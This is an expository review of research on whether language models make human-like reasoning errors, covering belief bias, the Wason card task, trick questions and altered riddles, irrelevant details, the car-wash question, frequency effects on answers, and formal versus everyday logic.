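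The researchers also looked inside one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A decoder trained on the output of its vision component identified which dot a line pointed to with an average error of 0.61 dots, while the model's own answers were off by 4 to 6 dots. In the middle layers of its language component, "1" briefly became the most likely answer, before later layers replaced it with numbers around 5. Watanabe and colleagues take this as a sign that the model identifies the right dot and then overrides it with a human-like answer.

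The decoder shows that the information is present, but not that the language component can use it. The brief appearance of "1" is more ambiguous, because counting dots also commonly starts from 1. It would help to move the correct dot to, for example, seventh place. The models could then err in either direction, and a 7 in the middle layers would be hard to explain unless the model had worked out where the line was going.

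## Do language models make the reasoning mistakes people make?

Language models from 2022 and 2023 made several well-known human reasoning mistakes, some of them more often than people do. Newer models avoid many of these mistakes but still fail on some questions that most people get right. Part of the comparison is easier with text than with pictures, because a researcher can change one word of a problem and know the new correct answer. But famous puzzles, like famous illusions, appear all over the internet with their explanations, so a model may have learned the answers in training.

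### Arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People sometimes reject a valid argument because its conclusion is unbelievable, such as "All mammals can fly, and all whales are mammals, so all whales can fly." This argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. People very often accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable, such as "All students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays." This conclusion doesn't follow, since the essay writers might all be non-students.

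*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested five language models and people on newly written arguments that the models couldn't have seen in training. Like the people, all the models were more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one. In both people and models, the bias was mainly a tendency to accept a believable conclusion whether or not it followed.

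The individual problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models, even after allowing for whether each argument was valid and its conclusion believable. The correlation was about 0.26 (t = 4.98, with 345 degrees of freedom). Models also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer, but that correlation was only about 0.11. Both links are reliable but weak, and some of the overlap could arise because certain logical forms are hard for any reasoner.

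A card puzzle called the Wason selection task gave a more mixed result. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, you need to turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. People often choose D and 3 because the rule names them, a tendency psychologists call matching bias. They do better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. Lampinen and colleagues found that realistic rules also helped the models, but only marginally for two of the five.

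But when the models got the puzzle wrong, they chose the two matching cards less often than people did, and more often included a card such as F, which can't break the rule. People and models therefore did poorly on the same versions but didn't always make the same mistake. The models' errors also depended on how the researchers converted probabilities into a choice, and one method made them more like people's in some cases.

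Matching, or choosing the cards named in the rule, can produce the right answer. If the rule is that a card with D on one side does *not* have 3 on the other, the correct cards to turn over are D and 3. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that matching can raise accuracy in this way, so a correct choice doesn't necessarily come from logical reasoning.

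Belief bias has almost disappeared from the answers of some later models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured accuracy separately for arguments where logic and belief agreed and for those where they conflicted. Five of its 14 models show the range:

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
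| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Extended reasoning doesn't guarantee the improvement, since the Qwen model is designed to reason at length before it answers. A tiny gap when accuracy is near 100% also doesn't prove that belief has no influence. On the easiest task in Lampinen and colleagues' study, people and models were nearly always right and belief had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it still affected the models' confidence. The bias might therefore return with harder arguments.

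### Trick questions

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people's first thought is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave ten OpenAI models 150 new questions of this type and two similar types, and had 455 people each answer a few of them.

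| Who answered | Correct | Expected trap answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest and oldest models mostly gave irrelevant or confused answers, so the human-like mistake appeared only once models could understand the question, and then disappeared. The same happened with questions that contain a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses (rather than Noah) took on the Ark. People fell for 64% of these questions and GPT-3 for 72%, but ChatGPT-4 noticed the problem in 88% of them. Follow-up questions confirmed that the models knew the relevant facts when they missed the false assumption.

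The figures of 80% and 55% don't show that GPT-3 was more biased than people, because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer. With that setting, a model that perfectly predicted what people say would always give the trap answer to any question where that was the most common human answer.

ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, which may partly explain why the mistake vanished. When the researchers told GPT-3 to use algebra, its accuracy rose from 5% to 28%. But written working can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right when told to answer as briefly as possible. It may also have seen many similar questions in training. After only two solved examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on questions such as "If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets?", where the right answer is the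 time stated in the question. On the bat-and-ball questions, which can be solved by subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result, it reached 78% after 30 examples.

A recipe of this kind will fail if the question changes. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), removed the phrase "more than" from the questions, and GPT-3 answered every one correctly. Plain subtraction is the right method without the phrase, so GPT-3 was probably subtracting both with and without it. A model that had learned to subtract and halve would solve the trick questions but fail the plain ones.

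### Riddles without the trick

Models do make this opposite mistake on riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles, changed a few words in each to remove the trick, and gave both versions to nine models and 100 people.

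| Who answered | Real riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

Models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. To test whether the models were recalling the original riddles, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A model that was generally weak at riddles would do worse on both versions, so this pattern is good evidence of recall.

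Fascendini and colleagues found that removing the trick from problems reduced models' use of inventive answers from 82.7% to 49.7%, and people's from 63.3% to 11.6%. The models' answers therefore depended partly on the problem's content, though less than people's did. This supports a milder claim than the paper's conclusion that models respond to how a problem looks rather than what it requires.

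The comparison also favours people in one respect, because they had no time limit, while the models ran without their extended reasoning modes and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini's high score shows that a model can handle most of the altered riddles.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found a similar mistake with the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a game-show player chooses a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two doors to show that the prize isn't there. The player then does better by switching to the remaining door. The researchers changed the problem so that the player should not switch, but several models still recommended switching.

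### Details that don't matter

Models can also go wrong when someone adds an irrelevant fact to a problem. For example, one problem asks how many bolts of fibre a shirt needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half as many of white. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a set of arithmetic problems in Bangla, adds that each bolt normally costs $5 and is on sale today, but the answer is still 3.

*DAGGER* (2026) measured the effect of such additions on small open models, also in Bangla. The accuracy of one ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 3B, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did better but still lost 14 to 20 points. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examined the internals of one reasoning model and found that it paid much more attention to the irrelevant words when its answer was wrong. This suggests that the words caused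 the errors, although a model that was already failing on a problem might also attend to more of the text. People would need to be tested on the same problems to show that only models make these mistakes, since extra numbers may mislead people too.

Another question of this kind asks whether you should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if you want to wash your car. You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose to drive, a better score than 48 of the 53 models achieved. But more than a quarter of the people chose to walk, so people and models share this mistake to some extent, even if some of the people clicked without reading carefully.

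A single question reveals little about how a model reached its answer, so *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash at various distances, and compared the results with those for a coffee shop, where walking is fine. Distance shouldn't affect the answer for the car wash, because the car has to be there. But in all seven models tested, the preference for walking fell with distance along a similar curve for both destinations. The need for the car reduced the odds of "walk" by a roughly constant factor at every distance, about 7 in one model and about 24,000 in another.

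The models thus treated the need for the car as something to weigh against the distance rather than as a requirement. Even GPT-OSS-120B did this. It correctly preferred driving in every version of the car-wash question at 100 metres, but distance still influenced its preference in a way that it shouldn't influence someone who has understood the problem. However, the test made the models answer immediately, without any written reasoning, and it didn't measure how people's preferences change with distance.

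The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model answers correctly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several instructions. The model was never right when given the question alone, but it was right 85% of the time when the instructions made it set out the situation and the task before choosing. Its failure was therefore at least partly one of performance rather than competence.

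*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions that ask for a plan or calculation for an impossible task, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time. Models scored lower on questions with more irrelevant numbers. As with ImageNet-A, these rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had got wrong.

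The models failed in two ways. In some written answers they never mentioned the problem, and in others they pointed it out but carried on with the plan. GLM-5.1 carried on in 86.2% of the cases where it had noticed the trap. Wu and colleagues found that models could often supply the missing common sense when asked about it outside the original task. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would not distinguish missing the trap from noticing it and going along with the request.

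### The pull of common answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from how language models learn rather than from known human mistakes. Models are trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text, so the researchers reasoned that models should do better when a task, its input or its correct answer is common in such text, even if frequency is irrelevant to the task.

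One test was to count the letters in a string. GPT-4 correctly answered 30 for a string of 30 letters, but also answered 30 for a string of 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29. Bayes' rule shows how that could tip the balance:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer}).$$

Suppose the evidence from a 29-letter string makes 29 three times as likely as 30, but 30 is ten times as common to begin with. Combining these gives odds of 10 to 3 in favour of 30, the wrong answer. The same preference for 30 would help with a 30-letter string, so GPT-4's correct answer there is hardly better evidence of counting than its wrong answer for 29 letters.

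How common a task is has just as clear an effect. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6 rather than 490.2. It also reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, but only 53% of the time when it wasn't. For decoding a simple cipher, the rates were 51% and 13%. It decoded one cipher as a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse, which had almost nothing to do with the hidden message.

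*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did far better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text.

These effects look very unlike human mistakes, since a person who counts 29 letters has little reason to say 30. But a preference for likely text could also produce belief bias, because "some students write essays" is a more likely sentence than "whales can fly". If so, the same process would cause both belief bias, which people share, and mistakes that people don't make. Researchers who studied only belief bias might then wrongly conclude that the model reasons as people do.

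### Sentences that divide language models

If likely text influences a model's answers, it matters whether the text a model rates as likely is also the text people rate as likely. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) tested this with nine older models, from simple tables of word pairs to GPT-2. The study asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to come across.

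All nine models predicted people's choices about equally well when the sentence pairs were drawn at random from Reddit. The researchers then searched for controversial pairs, which two models ranked in opposite orders. GPT-2, for example, ranked "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" above "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while ELECTRA did the reverse. All ten people who saw this pair chose the sentence about rust.

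Next, the researchers created new sentences by replacing words one at a time. GPT-2 rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" as much more probable than "You can reach his stories on an instant". Again, all ten people disagreed. GPT-2 still matched people best across the whole experiment, while the weakest models matched people far less than 50% of the time on the sentences designed to separate them from other models. By contrast, no robust model stood out on the controversial images of Reznik and colleagues.

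GPT-2 still fell short of the noise ceiling over all the trials. The most revealing pairs set a real sentence against an altered version that a model rated at least as probable. For instance, the search turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which ELECTRA rated no lower than the original. People usually preferred the real sentences, and every model predicted their choices worse than chance. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so the experiment can't show how well those would do, but tests that use only ordinary sentences can miss large differences between models.

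### Which mistakes remain?

By 2023, the best OpenAI model no longer made the bat-and-ball mistake, and plain syllogisms mislead several later models only a little. Models have also improved on trick questions in general. On SimpleBench, a set of misleadingly worded multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, o1-preview scored 41.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%. Doroshenko lists Claude Fable at 81.9% in June 2026, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The human average is 83.7%, but it comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so its margin of error is about 5 points either way. The newest of these models is therefore level with people rather than clearly ahead.

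Better scores on a fixed set of questions can come from better reasoning or from training on those questions. The car-wash question is so well known that later models were probably trained on text about it, so a correct answer from one of them is weak evidence that it now checks whether a plan can work. Researchers learn more from new questions with the same structure, and from versions where the answer reverses. For example, if you only want to ask for the car wash's opening hours, the right answer is to walk, and a model that has learned "drive" as the answer will get it wrong.

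Some human biases persist in reasoning models, but not always in the same form as in people. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models keep an earlier conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. The bias appeared in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, although extended reasoning suppressed it in one model, Qwen3-32B.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with similar models that answered directly. On its 30 problems, the reasoning models were no less biased than the others. The average bias of every model was in the opposite direction to people's, as if the models had overcorrected. Anchoring, where an earlier number pulls an estimate towards it, was the exception. A score that measured only the size of the bias would have made the reversed biases look like people's.

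### Where the answers come from

A language model may make human-like mistakes because it copied them from the human-written text it was trained on. This explanation doesn't apply to a network trained on labelled photographs. Lampinen and colleagues contrast copying with the possibility that people and models develop belief bias independently because it is useful. Most conclusions that people meet are both believable and true, so believability is a good guide when the logic is difficult. Favouring believable conclusions also helps a model predict the next word, because most text is believable.

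*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) provides some evidence from models' activations just before they judged whether an argument was valid or a statement plausible. The directions that represented "valid" and "plausible" were similar, and the more similar they were, the more strongly belief affected the model's answers. Interfering with one direction also affected judgements about the other property, so the overlap was more than a coincidence.

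The paper suggests that the overlap arises because valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises. A model could then confuse validity with plausibility without ever reading a faulty argument, which favours the second explanation. But the paper offers no direct evidence of the cause. A clear test would be to train one model on text without human logical errors and another on text with them, then compare their belief bias.

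The same analysis found that models that wrote out their reasoning showed less belief bias in their answers, although the concepts "valid" and "plausible" overlapped just as much inside them. Written reasoning therefore seems to work around the confusion rather than remove it. Similarly, people solve the card puzzle more often when they take longer, but this doesn't show that people and models follow the same steps.

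Some correct answers differ from people's because the models apply formal logic where people don't. Suppose someone points out that 2 + 2 isn't 5 and concludes that, if it is 5, a blue car is parked outside. This argument is valid in textbook logic, where an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true whatever follows, but hardly anyone else would accept it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 arguments of ten types, including some that are valid in logic but odd in conversation and others that are natural in conversation but invalid in logic. For instance, "You may have cake or fruit" normally means that you may have cake, but that doesn't follow in standard logic.

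Reasoning models were almost perfect when logic and everyday usage agreed. But on arguments like the one about the blue car, where the two disagree, they gave the everyday answer close to 0% of the time. Ordinary models that wrote out their reasoning often came closer to everyday usage, even when both kinds of model started from the same base model, so the additional training for reasoning probably caused much of the difference. Telling the reasoning models to use common sense helped only partly. However, annotators trained in logic decided what the everyday answers were, and a survey of ordinary people might give less clear results.

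Ozeki and colleagues also published part of a reasoning model's working on an argument of the blue-car type. The model replaced the sentences with symbols, rewrote "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q", and accepted the argument because "not P" was true. Few people would follow those steps without a course in logic. A model's written working doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but here both the working and the answer point to formal logic rather than everyday reasoning.
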